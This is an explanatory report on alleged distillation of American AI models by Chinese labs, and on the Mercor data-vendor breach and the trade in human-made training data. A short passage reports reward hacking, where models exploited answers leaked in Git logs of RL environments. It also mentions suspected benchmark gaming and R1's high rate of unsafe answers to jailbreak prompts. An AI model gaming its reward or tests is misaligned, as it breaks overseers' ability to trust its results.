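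In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work and said it had detected new methods of disguising the traffic, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that hid where the requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to questions about the memo, The News reported.

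OpenAI's claims about DeepSeek's conduct are specific, but they mainly concern the models DeepSeek was preparing to succeed R1. In written testimony to the same committee that April, Yusuf Mahmood went further, saying that DeepSeek had created R1 itself through a distillation attack. He cited a DeepSeek paper as describing the use of external data to improve the model. The R1 paper only weakly supports his claim, because Guo and colleagues say the reasoning examples came from DeepSeek's own models, with human annotators rewriting and checking some of them.

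During Nature's peer review of the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. They acknowledged that its base model had been trained on web data that included AI-generated text. In the paper's appendix, Guo and colleagues wrote that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3's base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. They said they had not added such answers on purpose.

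Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication." Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had never trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought other labs' results with the same recipe showed that it probably worked without them. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check directly.

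### How far R1 needed a teacher

DeepSeek's best evidence is a model called R1-Zero, which it trained from V3's base by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and a program checked the results. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting, a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then compared each answer's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

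*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive scores and less likely to produce those with negative scores. This requires questions with known answers but no teacher model.

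During this training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 scored 79.8%. If DeepSeek has described the experiment truthfully, it could achieve nearly all of R1's performance on this test without another company's reasoning traces.

The base model may have already absorbed such reasoning from the web, with reinforcement learning merely bringing it out. To address this possibility, Guo and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning took this model to 22.3% on the same competition, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. The gain is much smaller than R1-Zero's, but leaked o1 traces can't explain it. The experiment shows that the method works without a reasoning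 model to copy, though it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used other data when it built R1.

R1-Zero was also a poor product. Its answers mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. It scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions and 12.2% on a test of editing code, while the finished R1 scored 83.3% and 53.3%. DeepSeek made up the difference with several more training stages, including one on about 800,000 worked examples.

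Unlike a math answer, an essay can't be marked reliably by a program, and Guo and colleagues name writing as a task for which good automatic rewards are hard to build. A strong teacher model is most useful for such tasks, where it can supply examples or grade answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI list legal work, creative writing, question answering and assistant skills among what DeepSeek extracted. DeepSeek's statement to the referees concerned reasoning examples from OpenAI, so it doesn't rule out copying in these other areas.

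### What the dates rule out

Eight of the twelve entries on the agencies' list for DeepSeek are models that came out after the original R1, so DeepSeek could only have used them for later versions.

| American model on the list | Released | First DeepSeek release it could plausibly have served |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
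| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2, late 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, late 2025 |

The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano," don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI model. The last three models in the table also fall outside the agencies' period, which ends in mid-2025.

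The list is therefore much better evidence about DeepSeek's updates than about the original R1, the model that shook the stock market in January 2025. The fourth row has some independent support, since FDD reports that some developers claimed the updated R1 had learned from Gemini. If DeepSeek began large-scale copying only after R1, both its statement to Nature's referees and OpenAI's 2026 memo could be accurate.

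### Experiments on what a student learns

In 2023, many developers believed that they could reproduce ChatGPT cheaply by training open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights, trained on up to 150 million tokens of text, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The copies looked excellent at first. Crowd workers who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

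On tests of knowledge, coding and factual accuracy, however, the students did no better than the models they started from, and sometimes worse, even when trained on more data. They had learned to write confident, well-organized answers in ChatGPT's style, and the raters often missed the errors. A larger base model helped far more than extra ChatGPT answers did.

But copying a single skill worked well. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples resembling one set of factual questions, and a student model trained on them quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that task. This result would explain why the accused labs' prompts were narrow and repetitive.

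Reasoning models gave student models more to learn from. Guo and colleagues trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion weights. One copy learned from the 800,000 examples DeepSeek had prepared for R1. The other trained without a teacher model, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning with 512 attempts in each step.

| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on the R1 examples | R1, the teacher |
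|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (math problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled student beat the self-taught model in every comparison. It closed 78% of the gap between that model and R1 on competition math and 43% on science questions. Science questions depend more on facts, which a small model has less room to store. A student with 1.5 billion weights scored 33.8% on them.

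The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 29 times as many as the largest dataset in the 2023 study. They also contained full reasoning, and the base model was much stronger. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

A student model can learn a good deal from far fewer examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning traces from one of Google's Gemini models for 1,000 carefully chosen questions. They then trained a version of the same 32-billion-weight model on the traces, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or seven more correct answers out of 30. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it suggests that even the 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in Anthropic's February count could be enough to matter.

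These results don't give a direct estimate of what DeepSeek or Moonshot gained. In the R1 experiment, the student was a small fraction of the teacher's size and learned from complete reasoning traces. Moonshot's models are very large, it runs its own reinforcement learning, and Anthropic tries to hide Claude's full reasoning. A strong student probably gains less from each example, because it can already do more of what the example teaches.

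### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and promised performance close to that of Anthropic's Fable 5, Gordon reported in *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026). But Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Some critics suspected that Moonshot had trained K3 specifically to do well on benchmarks.

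Within weeks, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by covertly distilling Fable and had used Nvidia GB300 servers in Thailand to get around US export controls (Park, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Moonshot had not responded at the time. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to the summary accompanying the translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* by CSET, a Georgetown University research center. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI also said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3.

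The timing limits how much Fable 5 could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, only 37 days before Moonshot unveiled K3. DeepSeek took about 54 days to pretrain V3 on its 2,048 chips, and K3 was the largest open-weight model yet. Moonshot had therefore almost certainly begun pretraining K3, and probably finished, before it could buy any answers from Fable.

Post-training is much quicker than pretraining. DeepSeek's main reinforcement learning runs took about eight days for R1-Zero and about four for R1, on 512 chips. Moonshot could have collected Fable's answers in June, trained on them and still met its launch date. That training might have considerably improved K3's coding and its work as an agent, but it can't have supplied most of K3's general knowledge.

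Earlier models may have contributed more. The agencies list 18 entries for Moonshot, including several older versions of Claude and GPT, and say GPT-4o data went into the earlier Kimi K2. Neither the White House nor the agencies have published an estimate of how K3 would have performed without the copied data.

### Core strategy or one input among several

The agencies base their claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those facts show that the labs wanted the data badly, but they are weaker evidence of how much it improved their models, since a lab with cheap access might collect millions of answers for a modest gain.

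Computing power provides a better argument for this view. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average since 2023. Something must make up for the shortage of chips, and copied outputs are an obvious candidate. But Just Security, which supports sanctions on the labs, concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the gain from any one campaign.

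Followers also need less compute for reasons unrelated to distillation. If better methods halve the compute required every eight months, the historical average mentioned earlier, a lab that matches a result seven months later needs about 55% as much. It can read published research and study open-weight models, and it knows the goal is reachable.

DeepSeek has also contributed methods to the field. Sun said that almost all 2025 work on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 in some way. DeepSeek says it improved V3's reasoning by distilling from its own R1 series. A lab can therefore depend heavily on distillation without using an American model as the teacher.

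The accusers also point to computing power. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Kratsios made his claim about servers in Thailand alongside the one about Fable. If those allegations are true, the labs had more computing power than official accounts suggest, and less of their progress has to be explained by distillation.

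The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, tried to track the gap over time in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), using an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The values are approximate readings from a chart. The best Chinese model trailed the best American one by about 26 points in September 2023, about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and about 9 that November. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

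Distillation alone doesn't easily explain when the gap narrowed and widened. As SCSP writes, "Convergence does not establish causation." Most of the narrowing came before the large campaigns that Anthropic and the agencies describe, and the gap grew again during 2025, while several of those campaigns were under way, though it might have grown further without them.

Only the labs can settle how much distillation helped, by training the same model with and without the copied data and comparing the results. No one has published such a test. On current evidence, distillation probably gave the Chinese labs a substantial shortcut in post-training, especially for agents, coding and writing. It doesn't appear to have been the main source of the original R1's reasoning, and how much it contributed to K3 is unknown.

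### Why a copier trails and still catches up

A lab that only copied would always be behind. It can't start until the teacher model is on sale, and by the time it has gathered answers and trained on them, the teacher's developer is working on a successor. It also learns only from the questions it thinks to ask. Guo and colleagues, whose experiments got strong results from distillation, concluded that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

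Copying can nevertheless keep a follower close. Suppose that every six months, the leader's own research extends its lead by *a* points, and the follower then closes a fraction *f* of the total gap by copying. If the gap was *g*, it becomes

(1 − *f*) × (*g* + *a*)

In an invented example, the leader starts 9 points ahead and adds 3 points to the gap each round. Without copying, the gap grows to 12, then 15, then 18. If copying closes half of the widened gap each round, the gap shrinks to 6, then 4.5, then 3.75, and eventually settles at 3. If better defenses limit copying to closing a quarter of it, the gap stays at 9. Copying can therefore matter a great deal without ever putting the copier ahead.

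A capable lab can distill several American models and keep what each does best, as the agencies allege, and then improve the result with its own reinforcement learning. In a narrow area where answers can be scored automatically, the new model could outperform all the models it was distilled from.

### Military uses

A military that wants a small model for one job doesn't need to match the frontier. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington defense policy institute, examined more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patent applications. They found that several institutions linked to the military had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). The researchers did the distilling themselves rather than going through DeepSeek or Moonshot, and they were attempting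 the kind of narrow copying that already worked in 2023. The papers and patent applications don't prove that the armed forces have put any of these systems into service.

The other route to the military is through the commercial labs. Jamestown has documented dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and FDD says the military uses DeepSeek in its healthcare system. SCSP found documented state use of, or research on, DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. A contract for a DeepSeek system doesn't show how much of that system's ability came from the outputs of American models, so the uncertainty about R1 and its successors also applies to the military systems built on them.

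Safeguards don't automatically carry over from a model to one trained on its outputs. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 without an external filter gave unsafe answers 86% of the time to prompts designed to defeat safety training, compared with 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests don't show that distillation caused the difference. But anyone who downloads R1's weights can run it without the filter, and DeepSeek can't revoke their access.

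## The Mercor breach and the market for human-made training data

Distillation gives a lab the answers of somebody else's model. Labs also pay people to write good examples for post-training, and the leading labs do much of this through outside companies called data vendors. One of the most valuable is Mercor, a three-year-old San Francisco company whose customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In spring 2026, Mercor confirmed a security breach. By the end of the year, it was also at the center of an argument about American vendors that sell to Chinese labs.

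### What a data vendor makes

AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like, because a program can't reliably grade a financial analysis or an advertisement, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature about these professionals on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

One of them, who goes by the name Katya, lost her work in content marketing to AI and then took a job with Mercor. She joined several hundred people writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each item took hours, and reviewers then checked it. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client." Two days after Katya started, the project stopped without warning. Her next job was to rate real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot had followed instructions. Many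 of these conversations were with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practicing English.

Each of these products suits a different kind of training. The ideal answers serve as text for supervised learning, and the ratings go into RLHF. The list of criteria, or rubric, turns an open-ended task into one that reinforcement learning can score. If criterion *i* carries *wᵢ* points, and *sᵢ* is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

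Σ *wᵢsᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

A rubric for reviewing a supply contract might give 5 points for noticing that nothing limits the buyer's liability, 3 for suggesting better wording and 2 for staying under a page. An answer that spots the problem in half a page but offers no fix scores 7 out of 10, or 0.7. A grader, often another model, can apply the same rubric to thousands of attempts, so a few hours of a lawyer's work can be used in a lot of training.

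RL environments take more work to build. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation of the data trade by a Chinese technology publication, divides them into a task, a simulated workplace and a verifier that scores the result. In one of its examples, a boss writes only that he wants to go to Shanghai next week to see someone. The model has to find out whom, check the calendar for clashes and book the trip. The vendor has to supply a company's mailbox, calendar and ticketing system, make them respond to whatever the model does, and reset them all before the next attempt. Some vendors buy the old emails and records of bankrupt companies to fill these workplaces. The verifier can't only check that an email went out, because the model may have sent it to the wrong person or left out the attachment. Experts break such requirements into rubrics of 40 or 50 points, sometimes more than 100.

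### Checking and pricing

A model trained in an environment with a loophole learns to exploit it. Xiaomi published the environments used to train one of its MiMo models. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of them leaked information through their Git logs, which record past changes to the code. A model that finds the correct fix in the log earns full marks without working out the fix itself.

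Buyers run their own check, called ablation, in which they train one version of a model with a new batch of data and one without it, then compare the two. Chinese buyers have become strict about this because, according to Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a 5-million-yuan order can pass through several layers of subcontractors until the workers at the bottom receive 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. These workers label the first 5% carefully and pad out the rest. Labs now blacklist vendors they catch doing this. Subcontracting is also a security problem, since every layer adds people who can keep a copy of the data.

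Vendors price an item by how long it takes to make and what the expert usually earns. In China, 硅星人's sources quoted 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a real user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost between $1.5 million and $4.4 million. Environments cost far more. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly pay over $1 million for one, according to *The data industry is still immature*, though an environment can hold many tasks.

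The price also depends on who else gets the data. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president at Mercor, told 硅星人 that labs help design some datasets and keep them to themselves, while vendors may sell others to several customers and spread the cost. A rival can lawfully buy only the datasets that vendors sell to several customers.

### What a rival could learn from a rubric

The ideal answer to one legal question has little value, but a few thousand rubrics from the same project show what the lab rewards, how finely it divides a task and how it stops a model from earning points for empty phrases. A lab also has little reason to pay for tasks its model already does well, so a list of its current orders partly reveals the model's weaknesses.

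Project plans also include quantities and dates, so a competitor that learned a lab had ordered 50,000 tax accounting tasks for delivery by June could guess what the lab's next model would be good at and when it might appear. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) lists data selection criteria, labeling protocols and training strategies among the secrets a vendor may hold. A rival could rebuild a dataset more easily than work out the method behind it.

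OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy, which already gives outsiders a fair idea of what the company wants its models to do. But it doesn't show which of those occupations OpenAI is spending money on this quarter, or which approaches it tried and dropped.

### Mercor's business

Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% of it, or $559 million, came from companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be about $410 million. Its gross margin rose from around 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. 茄子 took these figures from a financial document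 obtained by The Information, a technology news site. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) gives the same figures but is probably not an independent source.

The split with contractors allows a rough check on prices. The advertisement that first led Katya to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour. At that rate, four hours of writing and one of review would cost $225. If contractors get two-thirds of what the customer pays, the customer pays about $340, which is within the range Chinese vendors quote for a record of a user's actions, although the two products aren't identical.

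These are small amounts for a leading lab. In six months, all model developers together paid Mercor about 6% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the same period. Handshake, a competing vendor, estimates that several leading AI companies spend close to $1 billion a year on human-made data (黄, 2026, *本周AI项目推荐｜智能知识、Copula Lab、UniPat…谁在给中国模型造后训练数据与考场？*). Handshake presumably means $1 billion each, since Mercor's sales alone were running at $2 billion a year in June. Handshake sells this data, so its estimate deserves some caution.

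### The March 2026 breach

The Mercor breach began with an attack on LiteLLM, a free third-party library that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. A hacking group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and through it obtained a LiteLLM maintainer's login details. In late March 2026, the group used them to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the public store from which Python programmers download packages.

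The added code searched each computer for passwords, API keys and credentials for cloud accounts and databases, and sent them to the attackers. In one of the two versions, it ran whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. The Next Web reports that the packages were online for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM gets 97 million downloads a month, which averages about 90,000 every 40 minutes, though many of those would have been older, clean versions.

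Mercor acknowledged that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). It said it had acted promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were examining it. The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data and posted samples on its own website. The samples appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

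How Lapsus$ got the data is unclear. Security researchers at Wiz believe TeamPCP had begun working with the gang, which would explain it. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the claims. The breakdown that circulated afterward comes from court filings and the hackers.

| Alleged contents | Size |
|---|---|
| Source code of Mercor's platform | 939 gigabytes |
| Database of users | 211 gigabytes |
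| Video interviews and identity documents | about 3 terabytes |

Interviews and identity documents would make up nearly three-quarters of the alleged total. Training data is not listed separately, but this proves little, because text files are tiny next to video and may be included in another entry. A hundred thousand rubrics of 20 kilobytes each would fill 2 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the total.

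When Nolan wrote in early April, no one had confirmed reports that the stolen data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Meta nonetheless suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to Wired, and had not resumed it by late July. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. Google was reportedly assessing its exposure, and Anthropic had made no public comment by April 4.

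Contractors soon sued Mercor. Lisa Gill of Hawaii filed the first class action on April 1, alleging that the company's poor security had put more than 40,000 people at risk of identity theft. Mercor later faced at least seven such suits, according to *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. The plaintiffs also object to Mercor having collected some of the data at all, including biometric data and screenshots of their computers.

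Mercor requires contractors such as Katya to install monitoring software that takes screenshots, and a screenshot taken while someone is writing a rubric will usually show the rubric. If hackers stole the screenshots, they may have copied the labs' work even without reaching the folders where Mercor stores it.

### One vendor, several rivals

A lab can guard its own buildings and networks, but it doesn't control a vendor's database, the vendor's other customers and contractors, or the free software the vendor's engineers install. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week. Katya's managers withheld the client's name, which limits what one careless worker can reveal but doesn't stop someone who copies the vendor's central records from learning it, because those records have to link each project to the customer who pays for it.

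Sharing a vendor also makes an attack more worthwhile. In this invented example, four labs each have data worth $20 million to a thief, who spends $5 million on an attempt and succeeds one time in five. If every lab uses a different vendor, an attempt on any of them loses money on average:

0.2 × $20 million − $5 million = −$1 million

If all four labs use the same vendor, one attempt can reach everything:

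0.2 × $80 million − $5 million = $11 million

An attack on a vendor can become profitable when the vendor serves more labs, even if the thief is no more skillful and the vendor's defenses are no weaker. A vendor serving four labs would therefore need better security than one serving a single lab to be no more attractive to thieves.

Vendors have some reason to provide security, since customers can leave. Google planned to drop its supplier Scale AI after Meta invested in the company, because rival labs feared that technical and strategic details would reach Meta, according to a Reuters report cited in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. Labs evidently worry about competitors that invest in their vendors as well as about hackers.

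Mercor's experience suggests, though, that the penalty for a breach can be mild. Its revenue kept growing through the spring without Meta. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that by July the company had bought Deeptune, a maker of RL environments, and was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double that of the previous October. The lawsuits may still prove expensive, but they would compensate contractors for lost privacy. A lab that lost a six-month advantage in tax accounting would still have to absorb the loss or bring its own claim.

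Staff can carry information between vendors without any hacking. A manager who moves will remember which kinds of tasks customers kept ordering. In February 2026, Mercor offered employees of Micro1, a competitor, signing bonuses of $500,000 to $2 million, according to Forbes' *The AI Talent Wars Have Hit Data Labeling* (2026).

### Extortion and use

Lapsus$ makes money by threatening to publish stolen data, so passports and Social Security numbers are at least as valuable to the gang as training data. The threat to expose 40,000 contractors' data gives Mercor a reason to pay. The gang also has to advertise, so it posts samples to prove it has the files. It began auctioning the Mercor data on criminal forums, according to The Next Web.

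A rival lab, by contrast, would ignore the identity documents, which bring legal risk and no benefit, and look for rubrics, environments and plans. It would want to keep the theft secret, because otherwise the victim could change its plans and other labs could look for the same files. Publication would destroy much of the value the rival had hoped to gain.

Gangs announce their thefts and sometimes exaggerate them, but a company that copied a vendor's rubrics to train its own models would not publicize it. The publicly known cases are therefore a poor guide to how often rivals take training data. The Mercor breach is evidence that somebody could get into Mercor's systems, but not that a lab has done so.

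An auction can serve both motives, since a lab could buy the stolen data from the gang. But the lab would have to trust criminals to deliver what they promised and not sell it to other bidders as well. It would also risk a lawsuit and damage to its reputation for data that may be out of date in months. Most labs would find it easier to buy data from legitimate vendors.

### The $500 million figure

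Chinese labs buy training data in the United States. The usual estimate, from a Forbes report of August 5, 2026, is that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk adds that both entrepreneurs are in the data business and that the executives were estimating the size of the market. Forbes therefore got the figure secondhand, from people who benefit if investors think the market is large, and it is neither audited spending nor a sum of known contracts.

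Known sales account for less than a fifth of the $500 million. Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese labs. Its revenue that quarter was probably between $307 million (half its first-half total) and $500 million (three months at June's rate), so 2% would be $6 million to $10 million, or $25 million to $40 million a year. AfterQuery, also an American vendor, has at least $50 million in recurring revenue from Chinese customers. The remaining $400 million or more would have to come from sales by Surge AI, Turing and other vendors. Surge had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, so it could have made a good share of those sales, but this is a guess.

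Z Finance puts China's entire core budget for advanced training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million to $300 million. That is well below what Forbes reports for American firms alone. The two figures could both be right, since the Forbes figure covers all labeling, including routine work that Z Finance may leave out. It is safer to read the $500 million figure as a sign that the trade runs to hundreds of millions of dollars, and it may be near the upper end of what is plausible.

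Even taken at face value, it averages $83 million per lab, about a twelfth of Handshake's estimate for a leading AI company.

Some Chinese labs also seem to prefer making their own data. After visiting several of them in the spring, including Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi, the American researcher Nathan Lambert concluded in *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (2026) that they tended to build their reinforcement learning data instead of buying it. *The data industry is still immature* gives poor quality as the reason and says ByteDance and Alibaba have their own annotation teams. But six months after Lambert's visit, 硅星人 found that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had increased their outside purchases during 2026, DeepSeek had created a post for buying data, and MiniMax had recently started to set up a purchasing process, while Moonshot still bought little.

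### What American vendors sell to Chinese labs

On November 11, 2026, ChinaTalk, a publication that covers Chinese technology and policy, named nine vendors in connection with work for Chinese labs: Mercor, Surge AI, Turing, AfterQuery, Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. The evidence and the type of work differed by company, and ChinaTalk did not claim that all nine had sold RL environments. Its most specific finding came from data indicating that Mercor sold Alibaba environments for software engineering. Forbes had earlier described messages about a purchase between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify the product.

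SemiAnalysis, a research firm, believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these environments contributed a great deal to Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. This is hard to square with 硅星人's account, which says Moonshot seldom buys from outside suppliers, though both could be true if Moonshot made a few expensive purchases. If SemiAnalysis is right, some of the progress in these models that American officials attribute to distillation came from lawful purchases.

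In a guide dated September 1, Mercor reported that it had used 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists to post-train Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or about 54 more tasks solved. If the training tasks cost what Chinese vendors charge for work records, they would have cost between $280,000 and $2.8 million in total. The guide is a sales document and contains nothing about a purchase by Alibaba, but the result shows why a lab might be willing to pay for a couple of thousand good tasks.

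Labs can also gain some know-how from vendors' catalogs. Forbes reported that ready-made data may shorten the time Chinese labs spend testing training approaches, according to EconoTimes. A standard package offered to everyone suggests that earlier customers found something similar useful.

The subject of training material can raise separate concerns. Roko's Basilisk reported that Tencent wanted to buy material covering finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. ChinaTalk warned that training environments for cybersecurity or biology could have harmful uses, but it did not establish that vendors had sold any in those fields to Chinese labs. It also noted that coding tasks alone don't necessarily teach a model to hack.

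### The dispute over Mercor's Chinese customers

Critics in Washington objected to the sales in August. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, complained that American companies "package up our best human expertise and sell it" to firms with ties to the Chinese military (King, 2026, *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, New York Post). He wants vendors to choose between such customers and US government contracts. Surge has had small contracts with the US Army and Air Force, and Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July, according to *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (观察者网, 2026), a Chinese account of the same story. Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing did not answer the Post's questions.

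Chinese media saw the pressure as overreach. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI* (2026) pointed out that little of one vendor's revenue was at stake. That is a weak defense, because data that brings the seller little revenue can still be important to the buyer's model.

In early December, the founders of two other data vendors, Micro1 and Scale AI, publicly criticized Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients, Куликова reported in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, drawing on Forbes. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, confirmed that it had such clients but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue. He denied that Mercor was helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The 1% figure could be consistent with the 2% reported for the second quarter, since Mercor's total revenue was growing quickly and Chinese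 orders may have come in bursts.

On December 5, Scale published its own position in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*. Fenkell (2026) wrote that the company has a long-standing policy against training models for Chinese labs or selling them data, and that it has turned down revenue as a result. He argued that training data reflects the priorities of the labs that commissioned it and shows where American AI is heading. He also reported that two House committees had recommended in November that Congress examine the sales.

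Every party to this argument has a commercial interest in it. Micro1 competes with Mercor for customers and fended off Mercor's attempt to hire its staff. Scale also competes with Mercor, and it seeks military work. In a statement published while he was at a defense conference, Fenkell asked that suppliers to the armed forces serve only the United States and its allies, a rule that Scale already meets and some of its competitors don't. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 to win customers there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

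The two sides are also arguing about different things. Foody denies copying, and the Forbes and ChinaTalk findings, as EconoTimes summarizes them, include no case in which Mercor gave one lab's exclusive data to another. The critics' better argument doesn't depend on such a case. A vendor that has spent two years learning from OpenAI and Anthropic how to write a useful rubric will use that skill for its next customer, since no confidentiality agreement can make its managers forget what they learned. In that sense the sales very likely help Chinese labs catch up, as would sales of any other good product they need. How much they help is as hard to establish as it was for distillation, but vendors who boast to investors about the value of their data can't easily claim that it makes no difference in China.

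### What theft adds when data is for sale

A lab that can buy data has less reason to steal it. Let *V* be what a dataset is worth to the lab and *P* the price of a similar one on the market, so that buying brings in *V* − *P*. Stealing the original might also yield something the market doesn't offer, such as a competitor's plans, with an extra value of *E*. Using the earlier symbols, with *p* for the chance of success, *C* for the cost of trying and *qF* for the expected punishment, theft beats purchase only if

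*p*(*V* + *E*) − *C* − *qF* > *V* − *P*

If a dataset is worth $20 million and costs $4 million, buying it yields a net $16 million. If trying to steal it costs $1 million, works half the time and carries a 20% risk of a $50 million penalty, the thief can expect to lose $1 million on average, before counting any extra material taken with the dataset. Because the theft works only half the time, that material would have to be worth more than $34 million for stealing to be the better choice. A buyer also gets someone to repair the dataset when the environment crashes.

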